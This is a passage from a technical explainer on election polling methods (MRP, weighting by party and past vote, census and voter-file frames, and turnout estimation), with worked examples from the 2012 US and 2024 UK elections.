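| Men | 93% | 47% | −10 points | −4.6 points |
| Democrats, among people who identify with a major party | 45% | 50% | +85 points | −4.3 points |
| Left-handed people | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Graduates | 40% | 40% | +15 points | 0 |

A shortage of Democrats that most readers of a poll would barely notice distorts the estimate nearly as much as a sample that is 93% male. Weighting for left-handedness would remove no bias and make the estimate less precise. If graduates answer at the same rate as everyone else, weighting for education would not remove any bias either, but it would correct chance imbalances in particular samples.

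Adding a variable to the model helps only if it predicts both who responds and how they vote among people who are alike on the other variables. Gelman and colleagues note that adding variables makes it more plausible that respondents can stand in for the rest of their cell, because people in the same cell have more in common. Each added variable also multiplies the number of cells. Adding party, ideology and past vote, with three categories each, turned 6,528 demographic cells into 176,256.

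A model can also include a variable but divide it into categories that are too broad. YouGov's model for the 2024 British election had a single category for Asian voters. YouGov concluded in its review that the model would probably have done better in some key seats if it had separated voters of Indian ethnicity from those of Pakistani or Bangladeshi ethnicity.

### Cells with almost nobody in them

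Four days of Xbox polling produced about 67,000 interviews on average, so at least three in five of the 176,256 cells had no respondents. The model made a prediction for each empty cell by adding up effects estimated from respondents in other cells.

Suppose the Democrat has the support of 50% of men under 65, 60% of women under 65 and 40% of men aged 65 and over, and the sample has no older women. In log-odds, support is 0.4 higher among women than men and 0.4 lower among older people than younger people. A model without interactions adds these two effects, which cancel, and predicts 50% support among older women. If the true figure is 44%, the prediction is 6 points too high. This raises the estimate by 0.6 points in an area where older women are 10% of voters and by 1.2 points where they are 20%, so the error can be important in a retirement area even if it hardly affects the national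 estimate.

An interaction between age and sex wouldn't fix this. With no older women in the sample, there are no data to estimate the interaction for that cell, so it stays at zero. With five older women, partial pooling would keep it close to zero. If the sample had no women of any age, the effect for women would come from the prior, and the model would predict that they vote like men, with a wide interval.

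When a group has only a handful of respondents, they may also be unusual members of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection was plausibly strong in groups with few Xbox users. Their estimate of Obama's support among women aged 65 and over was still close to the exit poll's, at 49.5% against 48.5%, but they could not check it directly before the election. A forecaster in the same position has to assume that older women differ from older men in roughly the way that younger women differ from younger men.

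### The swing after the first debate

In mid-September 2012, Obama led by about 4 points in the Huffington Post's polling average. Most commentators thought Obama did badly in the first debate on October 3, and Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls, with an average lead of slightly over 1 point. Journalists and campaign professionals took this as a large shift in voter support.

Gelman and colleagues noticed something odd in two of the polls, both by the Pew Research Center:

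| Registered voters who... | September 12–16 | October 4–7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported Obama | 51% | 46% |
| Supported Romney | 42% | 46% |
| Recalled voting for Obama in 2008 | 47% | 42% |
| Recalled voting for John McCain in 2008 | 32% | 37% |

Between the September and October polls, Obama's support fell by five points, and so did the share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008. The debate could not have changed how anyone voted in 2008, so either people's memories shifted along with their opinions, or the October poll reached different kinds of people. Two separate samples are not enough to determine which happened, because nobody knows what the October respondents would have said in September.

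Gelman and colleagues could settle this question with the Xbox poll, which had interviewed many of the same people before and after the debate and had asked about their politics at the start. They took the users who had answered at least once before the debate and first adjusted their daily answers for demographics alone. This reproduced the media polls, with Obama dropping six points in four days. But Democrats had become much less likely than Republicans to answer, even within a single demographic cell such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. Adding party identification, ideology and 2008 vote to the model reduced the drop to between two and three points, and Obama stayed ahead throughout the campaign.

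They also looked at 12,425 people who answered in both the week before the debate and the week after. After adjustment, about 3% had changed their answer. Only 0.5% had moved from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% had moved from Romney to Obama. The most common change was from Obama to "other", which included the undecided.

The best evidence that the adjustment did not hide a real swing comes from the RAND American Life Panel. The adjustment could have hidden one if the Democrats who stopped answering were those whose support for Obama had weakened, because the loyal Democrats who kept answering would have represented them poorly. The RAND panel paid people two dollars an interview and got answers from about 80% of its 3,666 members, so a change in who answered could not have had much effect. Obama's lowest two-party share in that panel was 51%, close to the 50% in the adjusted Xbox series, while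 in Pew's polls he fell from 55% to 48%.

Another objection is that people who lose interest in polls may also lose interest in voting, so the raw drop could have been a useful sign of lower Democratic turnout. Gelman and colleagues did not model turnout and treat this possibility as speculative. They point out that Democrats were answering at their earlier rate again by the third debate, and that Democrats made up 37% to 39% of voters in every presidential election from 1984 to 2012.

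As in this episode, a demographic MRP model can shift every state forecast at once even when opinion has not changed. If Democrats across the country are less likely to answer polls for two weeks, the model cannot distinguish this from a national swing, and it will lower Obama's estimate in every state, including those with no respondents.

### Party identification can move

Adjusting for party is riskier in a poll that interviews each person only once. If every voter who switched to Romney also started calling themselves a Republican, weighting current party identification to a fixed target would hide even a huge swing. The Xbox panel avoided this problem because it used the party that respondents had named before the debate.

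Gelman and colleagues checked how much this mattered by keeping only the 327,432 first interviews, in which people gave their party and their vote intention at the same time. The resulting series looked much the same. This is reassuring for a six-week campaign, but party identification has more time to change between elections. *Non-voters lean Democratic again* (Morris, 2026) reports that the Democratic lead in party identification in Pew's 2026 data had returned to near its 2020 and 2021 level.

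Pollsters who weight by party also need a target for party identification. Gallup once argued against the practice, saying that no reliable target existed. The government does not measure party identification, and some states don't register voters by party. Pew now runs a large annual survey with a relatively high response rate, partly to provide a target. The poll that Morris runs with the survey company Verasight uses a three-year average of Pew's numbers, along with the 2024 election result. The choice of target affects the Democrats' estimated lead in midterm polls, as Morris (2026) explains in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*.

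An average over several years is less noisy but slow to reflect real change. Suppose Democrats are 48% of party identifiers for two years and 51% in the third. The three-year average is 49%, so a poll that uses it will have two points too few Democrats. If Democratic support is 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, this lowers the estimate of Democratic support by 1.7 points.

### The case for using past vote

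Unlike party identification, past vote has an official total, but American pollsters mostly avoided weighting on it for decades. In 2012, Pew Research Center argued that a sample's partisan balance was almost always the wrong thing to look at when judging a poll. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* that almost 70% of national election polls weighted on one or the other by 2024, and concludes that political weighting has made polls modestly more accurate. In *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations* (2026), she concedes that the practice has good arguments against it, many of which Pew used to make, but counters that response rates have fallen steeply and differential nonresponse between the parties has risen.

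Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* gives a further reason to weight by past vote. Polls underestimated Donald Trump's support in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and weighting corrects a nonresponse pattern better when it repeats than when it changes direction at each election. Pew had weighted its main panel by party since 2014 but still underestimated Trump's support in 2024. Before Pew added past vote to its weighting in June 2025, its surveys that year tended to have slightly too many Kamala Harris voters.

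Also adjusting for past vote moved Pew's estimates by less than half a point on average. In two of its panel surveys, 182 of 184 estimates changed by a point or less. The adjustment had little left to correct because the panel already matched the target for party. Pew warns that the effects may differ in surveys that use other methods, and that the adjustment may not work indefinitely.

### What people remember, and who votes again

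The most common objection to using past vote is that people misreport it. The survey company Verasight asked its panel members how they had voted the day after the 2024 election, and asked later recruits when they joined. The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him* compares those records with what the same people said in later polls, when Trump had become unpopular. About 6% of his voters no longer reported voting for him. Among those who disapproved of his performance, almost one in four no longer did, split about evenly between claiming to have voted for Harris and claiming not to have voted. Among those who still approved, 98% recalled their vote correctly. Among Harris voters, 18% of those who approved of Trump said they had voted for him, compared with 0.4% of those who disapproved.

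Errors like these can hide a real change in opinion. Suppose the last election was a 50–50 tie and a poll reaches a perfectly representative group of 100 people who voted in it. Six of the 50 Republicans have since switched to the Democrats and nobody else has changed sides, so the Democrats now have 56%. If three of the six say they voted Democratic last time, the recalled vote is 53–47 in the Democrats' favor. A pollster who weights the recalled vote back to 50–50 gets a Democratic share of 53.2% instead of the correct 56% that the unweighted poll shows, and so misses nearly half of the swing.

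In the past, pollsters more often saw people falsely claim to have voted for the winner. Weighting on recalled vote would then give too little weight to respondents who say they voted for the winner, and tend to understate the winning party's support. The direction of the error depends on how popular the winner is when the poll takes place.

Recording the vote soon after the election removes most of this problem, so the same adjustment can be safer on one panel than on another. Pew does this for most members of its main panel and also checks official records to see who voted. For its annual survey, Pew has little background information on respondents and has to ask them to recall their vote. YouGov records its British panelists' votes as soon as possible after an election, or at recruitment for those who join later. Later recruits may be recalling a vote from some years earlier, so panels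 with many recent recruits depend more on memory.

A second difficulty is that the electorate changes between elections. If the last election was a tie and 10% of Republican voters now stay at home but only 5% of Democratic voters do, returning voters split 51.4 to 48.6 in the Democrats' favour. Weighting likely voters to a 50–50 past vote would then overstate the Republicans by a little over a point. New voters have no past vote to match. A pollster can avoid some of this error by matching all adults, including those who did not vote, to the last election and estimating turnout afterwards. This was not possible with the Xbox frame, which consisted of people leaving polling stations in 2008 and so had no cells for people who did not vote that year but voted in 2012.

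Adjusting for past vote does not by itself force a poll to repeat the last result. In the example of the 100 voters, weighting by their *recorded* past vote would have given the correct 56%. The adjustment pulls the poll toward the last result when respondents misremember their past vote as matching their current preference, or when the pollster assumes that the same people will turn out.

The 2026 midterms cast doubt on whether adjusting for past vote is enough to repair a sample. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that Democratic supporters were more likely to take pre-election surveys, yet the polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Past-vote weighting that held the samples too close to 2024 could have caused this, as could turnout models that predicted too few Democratic voters. The size of the overall error isn't enough to tell the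 two apart.

### Two reviews of the 2024 British polls

The 2024 British election was a hard test of adjusting samples by past vote, because so many people had changed parties since 2019. Almost every poll overestimated Labour. YouGov's MRP model correctly predicted the winner in 92% of constituencies, but YouGov's review found that the sample had the wrong balance of Conservative loyalists and defectors.

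YouGov thinks the 2019 election may have been partly responsible. The Brexit Party, the forerunner of Reform UK, had stood down in many seats that year, so some of its natural supporters would have voted Conservative. The 2019 Conservative voters were therefore a mixture of committed Conservatives and future Reform voters, and a sample could include the right number of them but the wrong mixture. Suppose they make up 45% of both voters and the sample. If 50% of them stay loyal but only 46% of those in the sample do, the poll will understate the Conservative vote by 1.8 points.

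The review also found that the samples contained too many voters and too few non-voters. YouGov estimated turnout mostly from demographics, which limited the damage, but it also gave some weight to respondents' stated likelihood of voting. The company concluded that it would have been more accurate without those answers, and dropped them.

Focaldata, another British polling company, had left past vote out of its 2024 polls because it worried about false recall. Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) concludes that this looks to have been a mistake. The review reworks the company's final, unpublished national poll, which was an ordinary poll and not an MRP estimate:

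| Adjustments | Labour | Conservative | Labour lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Method used in 2024 | 40.1% | 23.9% | 16.2 points |
| With recalled 2019 vote | 39.3% | 23.2% | 16.1 points |
| With recalled 2019 vote and political interest | 38.2% | 23.7% | 14.5 points |

Labour's actual lead was about 10 points. On these figures, adjusting for past vote barely changed the estimated lead, because it lowered both main parties' shares. It helped mainly by raising the Liberal Democrats from 9.4% to about 11%, much closer to their result. Adjusting for political interest affected the lead more. People who follow politics closely are more likely to join online panels, and in 2024 they were also more likely to support Labour, so political interest predicted both who answered and how they voted. Focaldata points out that less engaged people in the United States have tended to favour Trump, so a sample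 with too many politically interested people can favour the left in both countries.

Political interest, like party identification, has the weakness that no census records it. Focaldata takes its targets from the British Election Study, an academic survey with an unusually high response rate, and then adjusts them because even people who answer that survey are probably more interested in politics than those who don't.

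The two variables together removed less than a third of the error in the lead. Focaldata attributes much of the rest to late changes of mind. When YouGov re-interviewed its respondents after the election, the share who said they had voted Labour was about 2.4 points lower than the share of the same people who had intended to. False recall probably doesn't explain the drop, because people who wrongly claim to have backed the winner would have raised Labour's figure. Applying YouGov's changes for every party brought Focaldata's reworked poll within a point of each party's result. Even without those changes, the reworked poll would have placed Focaldata second of 20 pollsters instead of seventh, though Focaldata chose its new adjustments after it knew the result.

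## How does the choice of census frame change the partisan balance?

Two forecasters can fit the same model to the same survey and still disagree about who is ahead, because they average the cells over different frames. If the cell predictions *p*<sub>c</sub> stay fixed, replacing one frame with another changes the estimate by

$$\Delta\hat{\theta} = \sum_c \left(\pi_c^{\text{new}} - \pi_c^{\text{old}}\right) p_c$$

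where π<sub>c</sub> is the share of the population in cell *c*. Take again the state where the Democrat has the support of 60% of graduates and 45% of everyone else. Graduates are 40% of adults, so a frame of adults gives the Democrat 51.0%. If graduates are 48% of the people who vote, a frame of voters adds 0.08 × 60 − 0.08 × 45 = 1.2 points. The estimate rises to 52.2%, and the Democrat's lead more than doubles, from 2.0 points to 4.4.

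As with an unbalanced sample, a wrong frame causes an error only if it moves people between cells that vote differently, because the changes in the cells' shares add up to zero. If the gap between graduates and others is 15 points, the frame must have the graduate share wrong by 17 points to cause an error of 2.5 points, roughly the amount by which the polls understated the Democrats in the 2026 midterms. With the 85-point gap assumed earlier between Democratic and Republican identifiers, getting their shares wrong by 3 points would be enough. Misjudging which party's supporters will turn out can therefore bias a forecast much more than a similar mistake about graduates.

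### Residents, adults, citizens and voters

Forecasters start from a wider population and narrow it to the people they expect to vote. The table shows an invented district where the model predicts that 65% of Hispanic people and 45% of others support the Democrat.

| Population in the frame | Usual American source | Hispanic share | Democratic estimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All residents | Census Bureau tables | 50% | 55.0% |
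| Adults | Census Bureau tables | 45% | 54.0% |
| Citizens of voting age | Census Bureau tables | 36% | 52.2% |
| Registered voters | Voter files | 32% | 51.4% |
| Likely voters | Any of these plus a turnout model | 28% | 50.6% |

The Hispanic share falls at each step because a larger proportion of the district's Hispanic residents are children, non-citizens, unregistered or unlikely to vote. Too broad a frame favours the Democrats here, but it favoured the Republicans in the state with the graduates. Real electorates differ from the adult population in both ways, so it is hard to predict which party a frame of adults will help.

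Most American frames start from the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's continuous household survey. It covers age, sex, race, education, income and citizenship, but not registration or voting. Morris builds his frame from the ACS's individual records, keeping only adult citizens. He sorts them into cells by sex, four age groups, five racial categories, six education levels, four income brackets and local area. To describe registered or actual voters, he multiplies each cell's population by its estimated registration or turnout rate.

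Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, estimated the 2020 and 2024 presidential votes in 436 congressional districts (counting the District of Columbia as one). They used a cruder frame based on each district's total population, including children and non-citizens. The frame has no cells for people who are not white, Black or Hispanic, which in effect assumes that they vote like the rest of their district. The 2020 estimates were too Republican in the most Hispanic districts, and Metrick and Wang suggest that counting non-citizens may have contributed to this error. But the table above indicates the opposite effect, since counting too many Hispanic residents makes an estimate too Democratic wherever the model predicts that they are more Democratic than their neighbours. The error therefore probably has another cause.

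### Turning adults into voters

A turnout model estimates *t*<sub>c</sub>, the probability that a person in cell *c* will vote. Bayes' rule then converts shares of the adult population into shares of voters:

$$\pi_c^{\text{voters}} = \frac{\pi_c\, t_c}{\sum_k \pi_k\, t_k}$$

If 72% of graduates and 52% of others vote, overall turnout is 0.40 × 72 + 0.60 × 52 = 60%, and graduates are 28.8/60 = 48% of voters. Turnout affects this share only through the ratio of the two rates, so if both fell by a tenth, graduates would still be 48% of voters. For the same reason, Metrick and Wang could scale their turnout estimates to match each state's total vote with almost no effect on the district estimates. The scaling multiplied turnout in every cell in a state by the same factor, apart from the 1.9% of cells in 2024 that they had to cap at 100% turnout.

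The cell predictions have to describe voters too. Suppose non-graduates are 45% Democratic overall, but 43% among those who vote and 47% among those who don't. The result among voters is 0.48 × 60 + 0.52 × 43 = 51.2%. A forecaster who switches to a frame of voters but keeps the prediction for all non-graduates will get 52.2%, a point too high. One possible remedy, according to *survey statistics weights and mrp for voters* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, is to include the turnout estimate as a predictor in the vote regression. The model can then predict different votes for likely and unlikely voters who are otherwise alike.

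Turnout is hard to estimate from surveys because too many respondents say they vote. Before and during the 2023 Estonian election, 91.6% of respondents in one telephone survey said they had voted or would vote, while actual turnout among comparable residents was 70.7%. Democracy Fund's *Methods Historic Turnout Project* (2025) reports that the Current Population Survey (CPS), the usual official source on who votes in the United States, also overestimates turnout by at least a few points, and by more in midterms. This happens even though the official CPS figures count everyone who skipped the question as a non-voter.

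Overreporting of turnout changes the frame when it alters the ratio between groups' turnout rates. Suppose half the non-voters in each education group claim to have voted. Reported turnout is then 86% for graduates and 76% for others. Graduates make up 43% of supposed voters instead of 48%, and the Democrat's estimated share is about 51.5% instead of 52.2%. If only graduates overreported, with half of their non-voters claiming to have voted, graduates would make up 52% of supposed voters and the estimate would be 52.9%. A forecaster therefore can't work out which party overreporting helps from its size alone.

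Once official turnout is available, analysts often correct the estimates with a method from Ghitza and Gelman's 2013 work on deep interactions. They add the same number to the log-odds of turnout in every cell of a region, chosen so that the predicted total matches the official count. In the example where both groups overreport, subtracting 1.0 lowers estimated total turnout to the correct 60%. Estimated turnout becomes 69% for graduates and 54% for others, so graduates are 46% of voters and the Democrat has 51.9%. The estimated gap in turnout between the two groups is still too small.

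In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026) fit the survey answers and the official counts together instead of correcting one with the other afterwards. In their simpler model, one set of group effects predicts both the survey answers and the number of votes in each region, with a term for overreporting in the survey. The official counts determine the overall level of turnout, and the survey provides most of the information about differences between groups. A more elaborate version also estimates whether people who answer surveys are more likely to vote than others in the same cell.

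On simulated electorates based on the Estonian census, the simpler joint model beat the 2013 method in 94% of comparisons, and its median error was about 30% lower on the study's main measure. For the real 2023 election, Niitsoo and colleagues had 1,192 telephone interviews and could check their estimates only against official turnout by age and gender, where all three methods did about equally well. The joint models overestimated turnout among the youngest voters, which in a forecast would favour whichever party young people prefer. The more elaborate joint model did best in most simulations, but it lost its advantage over the other two methods when slight random noise affected who answered. On the Estonian data, it differed from the simpler one only when the researchers supplied fairly specific assumptions about response rates and overreporting.

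These methods need official turnout figures, so they are mainly useful after the election. A forecaster can use them to estimate who voted last time, but still has to predict how turnout will change. Asking people whether they will vote is a weak guide. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, cite research that compared such answers with official records and found that past voting predicted turnout much better. They also cite evidence that Gallup's likely-voter questions favoured people excited by recent events, which exaggerated swings in the polls. When Morris tested his system on past elections, turnout estimates calibrated to the previous vote were more accurate than those that used stated intentions.

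Pollsters can also publish results for more than one electorate. In *Statement About Alternate Turnout Weighting*, McInturff and Horwitt reweighted one survey to a younger, more urban electorate with more voters of color, and then to an older, more rural one with more white voters without degrees. They also changed the mix of self-described 2020 voters in both versions. By the arithmetic above, even a small change in past vote could move the result more than the demographic changes.

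### What voter files add and what they miss

American states keep lists of registered voters and record who voted in each election, though not for whom. Commercial firms combine these lists into national voter files. Ghitza and Gelman used the file from one firm, Catalist, to make a frame of 191 million registered voters, with one row per person. They matched 17,424 people from 2012 pre-election polls to the file and predicted each registrant's vote from characteristics including race, age, party registration and recent turnout.

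Unlike census tables, a voter file has official turnout records, so there is no overreporting, and analysts can select everyone who voted in a past election or estimate who will vote in the next one. In many states it also has party registration, or at least a record of which party's primary a person voted in. Registration does not depend on what respondents tell the pollster, so a change of mood during the campaign cannot alter it as it might alter their stated party identification.

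Voter files also contain errors. In most states the official list does not include race, so Catalist estimates it with a statistical model, and education and income can be estimated this way too. The quality of the records varies between states. Matching sometimes attaches a respondent to the wrong person, such as someone with the same name and birth year. Party registration can also be badly out of date. Democrats had a 19-point registration advantage in West Virginia, which had been voting heavily Republican for president. The surveys had only 134 respondents there, too few for the model to estimate how poorly Democratic registration predicted the state's vote. Before Ghitza and Gelman adjusted their estimates to the actual county results, the estimates tended to overstate Obama's support slightly, and they suspect that quirks like this were the reason.

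The file available before an election also leaves out people who register late, and they may be younger or more mobile than other voters. Ghitza and Gelman combined a version from just before the election with one from the following May, partly to include these people, but a forecaster has only the first version.

Sources can disagree about the make-up of an electorate even after the election. White people were 78% of 2012 voters according to Catalist and 72% according to the exit poll. Ghitza and Gelman estimated that 43% of white voters supported Obama. He won 52% of the two-party vote, so their figures imply that about 84% of other voters supported him. Keeping those predictions but switching to the exit poll's racial mix would raise his total by about 2.5 points. Both sets of published estimates still match the actual result, because the exit poll has a lower figure for Obama's support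 among white voters, 40%. A forecaster has no result to match, so a disagreement of this size about the frame would pass uncorrected into the forecast. Ghitza and Gelman do not say which source is right.

### When the census publishes only separate tables

MRP needs the number of people in every cell, but to protect privacy, statistical agencies often publish only separate tables for small areas. Warshaw and Rodden, for example, could not include age in their estimates for state senate districts because no census table combined it with race, gender and education.

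The simplest way to fill the gap is to multiply the totals as if the characteristics were independent. If half the adults in an area are old and 40% are graduates, this puts 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of adults in the cell for old graduates. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Extending the Use and Prediction Precision of Subnational Public Opinion Estimation*, call the result a synthetic frame. They report that MRP with a synthetic frame usually does as well as ordinary MRP with the same predictors, and better when it lets the researcher add new ones.

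Age and education are not really independent, but in one case this makes no difference. Ornstein (2017), in *Subnational Public Opinion Estimation Using MrsP*, proves that the estimate is the same as with the true table if the effects simply add on the probability scale. Write the predicted support of age group *i* and education group *j* as *p*<sub>ij</sub> = β + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub>. Then

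$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,(\beta + a_i + b_j) = \beta + \sum_i \pi_i\, a_i + \sum_j \pi_j\, b_j$$

because adding up π<sub>ij</sub> over all education groups gives the total for age group *i*, and adding over age groups gives the total for education group *j*. The right-hand side contains only those totals, so every frame that matches them gives the same estimate.

The result fails if the model has an interaction. Suppose being both old and a graduate adds 0.20 to the probability of supporting the Democrat, on top of the two separate effects. If universities expanded only recently, old graduates might be 12% of adults instead of the 20% in the synthetic frame. The synthetic frame then overstates the Democrat's support by 0.20 × (20 − 12) = 1.6 points. The two totals allow any share of old graduates from 0% to 40%, and over that range the estimate varies by 0.20 × 40 = 8 points.

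Most election models are logistic, so their effects add on the log-odds scale and not on the probability scale. This hardly matters for weak predictors in a close race, but it matters for race and party. Suppose a logistic model without interactions predicts these levels of Democratic support:

| | Not a Democrat | Democrat |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Black voters** | 62% | 97% |
| **Other voters** | 18% | 82% |

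The effects of race and party cannot simply add as probabilities, because support among Black Democrats would then be 126%. Suppose 12% of voters are Black and 48% are Democrats. A synthetic frame that assumes independence makes Black Democrats 5.8% of the electorate, but if 85% of Black voters are Democrats, the true figure is 10.2%. The synthetic frame puts Democratic support at 52.4%, compared with 51.1% for the correct frame. The synthetic estimate is higher because the frame spreads Democratic identifiers too evenly across races, which moves some of them out of a group that would vote Democratic anyway. Metrick and Wang also use a logistic model and treat the characteristics in their frame as independent, which they list as a limitation. Their frame does not include party, so the error is probably smaller than in this example.

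A forecaster can avoid assuming independence by raking a survey's table of age by education to the census totals. This preserves the survey's odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and education go together. If that ratio is right, raking recovers the 12% exactly, even from a sample with far too many graduates. Local samples are too small to estimate the odds ratio, so researchers usually use the national one. The frame will then have too few old graduates in a town where retired professionals settle.

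Leemann and Wasserfallen also proposed an adjusted synthetic frame that uses survey correlations, but it rescales to each total only once and may not match all of them. In *Bounding MrP*, Moritz Marbach found mistakes in the code for both applications he re-examined. In Leemann and Wasserfallen's estimates of support for same-sex marriage in 174 state senate districts, the code gave each age group the effect of the next-younger one. Correcting this raised the typical (root-mean-square) error from the reported 9 points to 11, and adding age no longer improved on ordinary MRP.

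Census tables lack some useful variables. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* describes a frame that had to include party identification, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity alongside demographics. No official source has all of these, so Pew combined several surveys into a synthetic population.

Morris adds estimates of past vote and party identification to his ACS cells. He first estimates each cell's turnout and vote from surveys, using turnout checked against voter files where possible, then shifts the estimates on the log-odds scale until every state matches its official result. Next he estimates party identification from about 26,000 people in Pew surveys that recruited respondents by address, and adjusts the national total to a Pew benchmark. He does not use the poll he is analysing for this step, so a partisan skew in that poll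 cannot enter the frame.

A frame can match a total and still have the wrong people in its cells. In one test, Morris kept independents who lean toward a party in the independent group, which made up 39% of the frame. His estimate for Alaska in 2024 was off by 7.5 points. When he counted leaners as Democrats or Republicans, the error fell to 1.6 points. He chose this coding after comparing alternatives on the 2024 results, so the improvement may be smaller in a new election.

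Party identification has no official total. *Survey Statistics* (2026), another post on Gelman's blog, describes smoothing its estimated distribution over time, which stops a temporary surge in Democratic responses from moving the frame. But if Democrats are always too willing to respond, the smoothed target will also be too Democratic.

### Calculating the range of possible estimates

Marbach's alternative is to report every estimate that the published tables allow instead of choosing one way to fill in the missing cells. For each area, he solves two problems:

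$$\underline{\theta} = \min_{\pi} \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{\theta} = \max_{\pi} \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c$$

In both problems, the shares π<sub>c</sub> must be zero or more, add up to one and match every published total. The objective and constraints are linear, so these are linear programs, which standard software solves quickly even with many cells.

In the example with old graduates, let *x* be their share of the population. The totals then make the other shares 0.5 − *x* for old non-graduates, 0.4 − *x* for young graduates and 0.1 + *x* for young non-graduates. No share can be negative, so *x* must lie between 0 and 0.4. The estimate rises by 0.2 points for each extra point of *x*, so it can vary by 8 points across this range. If another source showed that old graduates were between 10% and 15% of adults, the estimate could vary by only 1 point.

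In a full MRP analysis, the cell predictions are uncertain too, so Marbach solves both problems for every posterior draw. He averages the lower ends to get the lower bound and the upper ends to get the upper bound, and also reports a wider interval that covers the uncertainty in the survey model.

He tested the method on four Swiss referendums that Leemann and Wasserfallen had analysed. The census had a joint table of age, gender and education for each of the 26 cantons, but no party identification, so he took each canton's party shares from the federal election results. The bounds were only 1.6 points wide on average. In three of the four referendums, even the worst choice of estimates within the bounds would have had a smaller mean squared error than ordinary MRP, which used party vote only as a canton-level predictor. Including party with an incomplete frame was therefore better than leaving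 it out of the cells.

The Swiss bounds were narrow partly because the model had no interactions between party and the census variables. When Marbach added these interactions, the average width rose from 1.6 to 4.6 points. Width also depends on how evenly the groups divide the population and how strongly they predict the vote. If a group makes up 2% of an area, none of its cells can hold more than 2% of the area's population, which leaves little room for error. Two groups that each make up about half the population can overlap almost completely or hardly at all. American elections combine evenly matched parties, very strong predictors and models with many interactions, all of which tend to widen the bounds. Marbach has not tested the method on votes for candidates.

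The bounds account only for uncertainty about the missing joint table and assume that the published totals are correct. In the Swiss example, the party totals describe federal election voters, whose party preferences may differ from those of referendum voters. If a total is wrong or comes from the wrong population, the true result can easily lie outside the bounds.

### A census table on the old district lines

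A frame can also be accurate but use outdated district boundaries. When Metrick and Wang first estimated the 2024 vote, they used ACS tables for the congressional districts of the previous election. Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, New York and North Carolina had since redrawn their maps. In those states, the frame covered the old districts, although the survey, the past results and the 2024 results were all for new districts with the same names.

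The error could have been large in a single district. Suppose a new map reduces a district's Black population from 50% to 30%, and the model predicts that 90% of Black voters and 40% of others support the Democrat. The old frame overstates the Democrat's support by 0.20 × 50 = 10 points. The software would not flag this error, because every district still matches a row in the table. Metrick and Wang caught an earlier mix-up of district tables only because it left eight districts with no data.

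With the old district lines, 17 districts had results outside their 95% intervals, four of them in Georgia and Louisiana. The model also understated the Republican share by more in districts with larger Black populations, after controlling for Hispanic population and the estimate itself. The regression coefficient was 3.2, so the understatement was about 1 point larger in a district whose Black share was 30 points higher. In the final analysis, the coefficient was 2.0 and no longer statistically significant.

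A census frame that uses old district lines can create such a pattern by itself. In the district above, the frame has too many Black residents, which makes the estimate too Democratic. If the regression takes its Black shares from the same table, as seems likely here, the district also appears to have a large Black population, so the error appears related to race. Metrick and Wang had already designed a variant of their nonresponse correction around this pattern before they found the mistake.

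They fixed two other things before the final analysis, so the old lines do not account for the whole improvement:

| Stage of the analysis | Districts outside their 95% interval |
|---|---:|
| Frame on the old district lines | 17 |
| Before correcting North Carolina's 2020 results | 14 |
| After correcting North Carolina's 2020 results | 9 |
| After changing the 2020 turnout model | 8 |

The North Carolina mistake came from the map, not the frame: Metrick and Wang had compared their 2020 estimates for the state's 13 districts with results for a different map. They use the 2020 errors to correct every district in 2024, so the mistake affected estimates across the country. Fixing it reduced the number of missed districts by five, and changing the turnout model reduced it by one more.

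That leaves at most three for the district lines, and even this is uncertain, because three runs of the same analysis on the old frame, differing only in their random simulations, had 12, 14 and 17 districts outside the intervals. The coefficient for Black population doesn't isolate the effect of the lines either, since Metrick and Wang report it for the old frame and for the final analysis, but not for a version in which only the lines had changed. The clearest sign that the lines mattered is that four of the 17 misses were in two of the five states with new maps.

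A forecaster in 2024 could not have fixed the frame this way, because the Census Bureau did not publish the ACS tables this requires for the new districts until January 2026. Morris's method does not need those tables. His cells belong to areas that the Census Bureau defines for its individual records, which often cross district boundaries. He uses census block populations to work out what share of an area's residents live in each district, then divides the area's cells in that proportion. This puts about the right number of people in each district, but it gives each part of a divided area the same mix of race, age and education. If the boundary separates a mostly Black neighbourhood from a mostly white one, the frame will make the two districts look more alike than they are.

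## Why can partisan bias remain when the sample matches the census?

Even if a frame has the right number of people in every cell, the forecast can still overstate one party's support, because the frame doesn't record how those people vote. If Democrats are more willing to take polls than Republicans of the same age, sex, race and education, the respondents in each cell will be too Democratic, and MRP will treat them as typical of the cell. This differential nonresponse can appear and disappear within days, as it did after the first debate in 2012, or last for several elections.

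### A tied cell

Suppose a cell contains 1,000 voters, 500 for each party. If 5% of the Democrats and 4% of the Republicans answer the poll, the pollster interviews 25 Democrats and 20 Republicans, a split of 55.6% to 44.4%.

The table applies the same two response rates to a state with three kinds of voter.

| Cell | Share of voters | Democratic support | Democratic support among respondents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
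| A | 30% | 30% | 34.9% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 55.6% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 74.5% |
| **State** | **100%** | **50.0%** | **55.0%** |

The estimate of Democratic support is still 5 points too high, even though the frame is exactly right. Poststratification averages the errors in the cells, and these errors don't cancel because they all favour the Democrats.

More interviews would leave the estimate unchanged but make the pollster confident of a Democratic lead that doesn't exist. With 45 respondents in the tied cell, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the interval easily includes the true 50%. With 4,500 respondents, the margin is 1.5 points and the interval runs from about 54% to 57%. Partial pooling can't fix this either, because it pulls an unusual cell toward the others, and here the others lean the same way.

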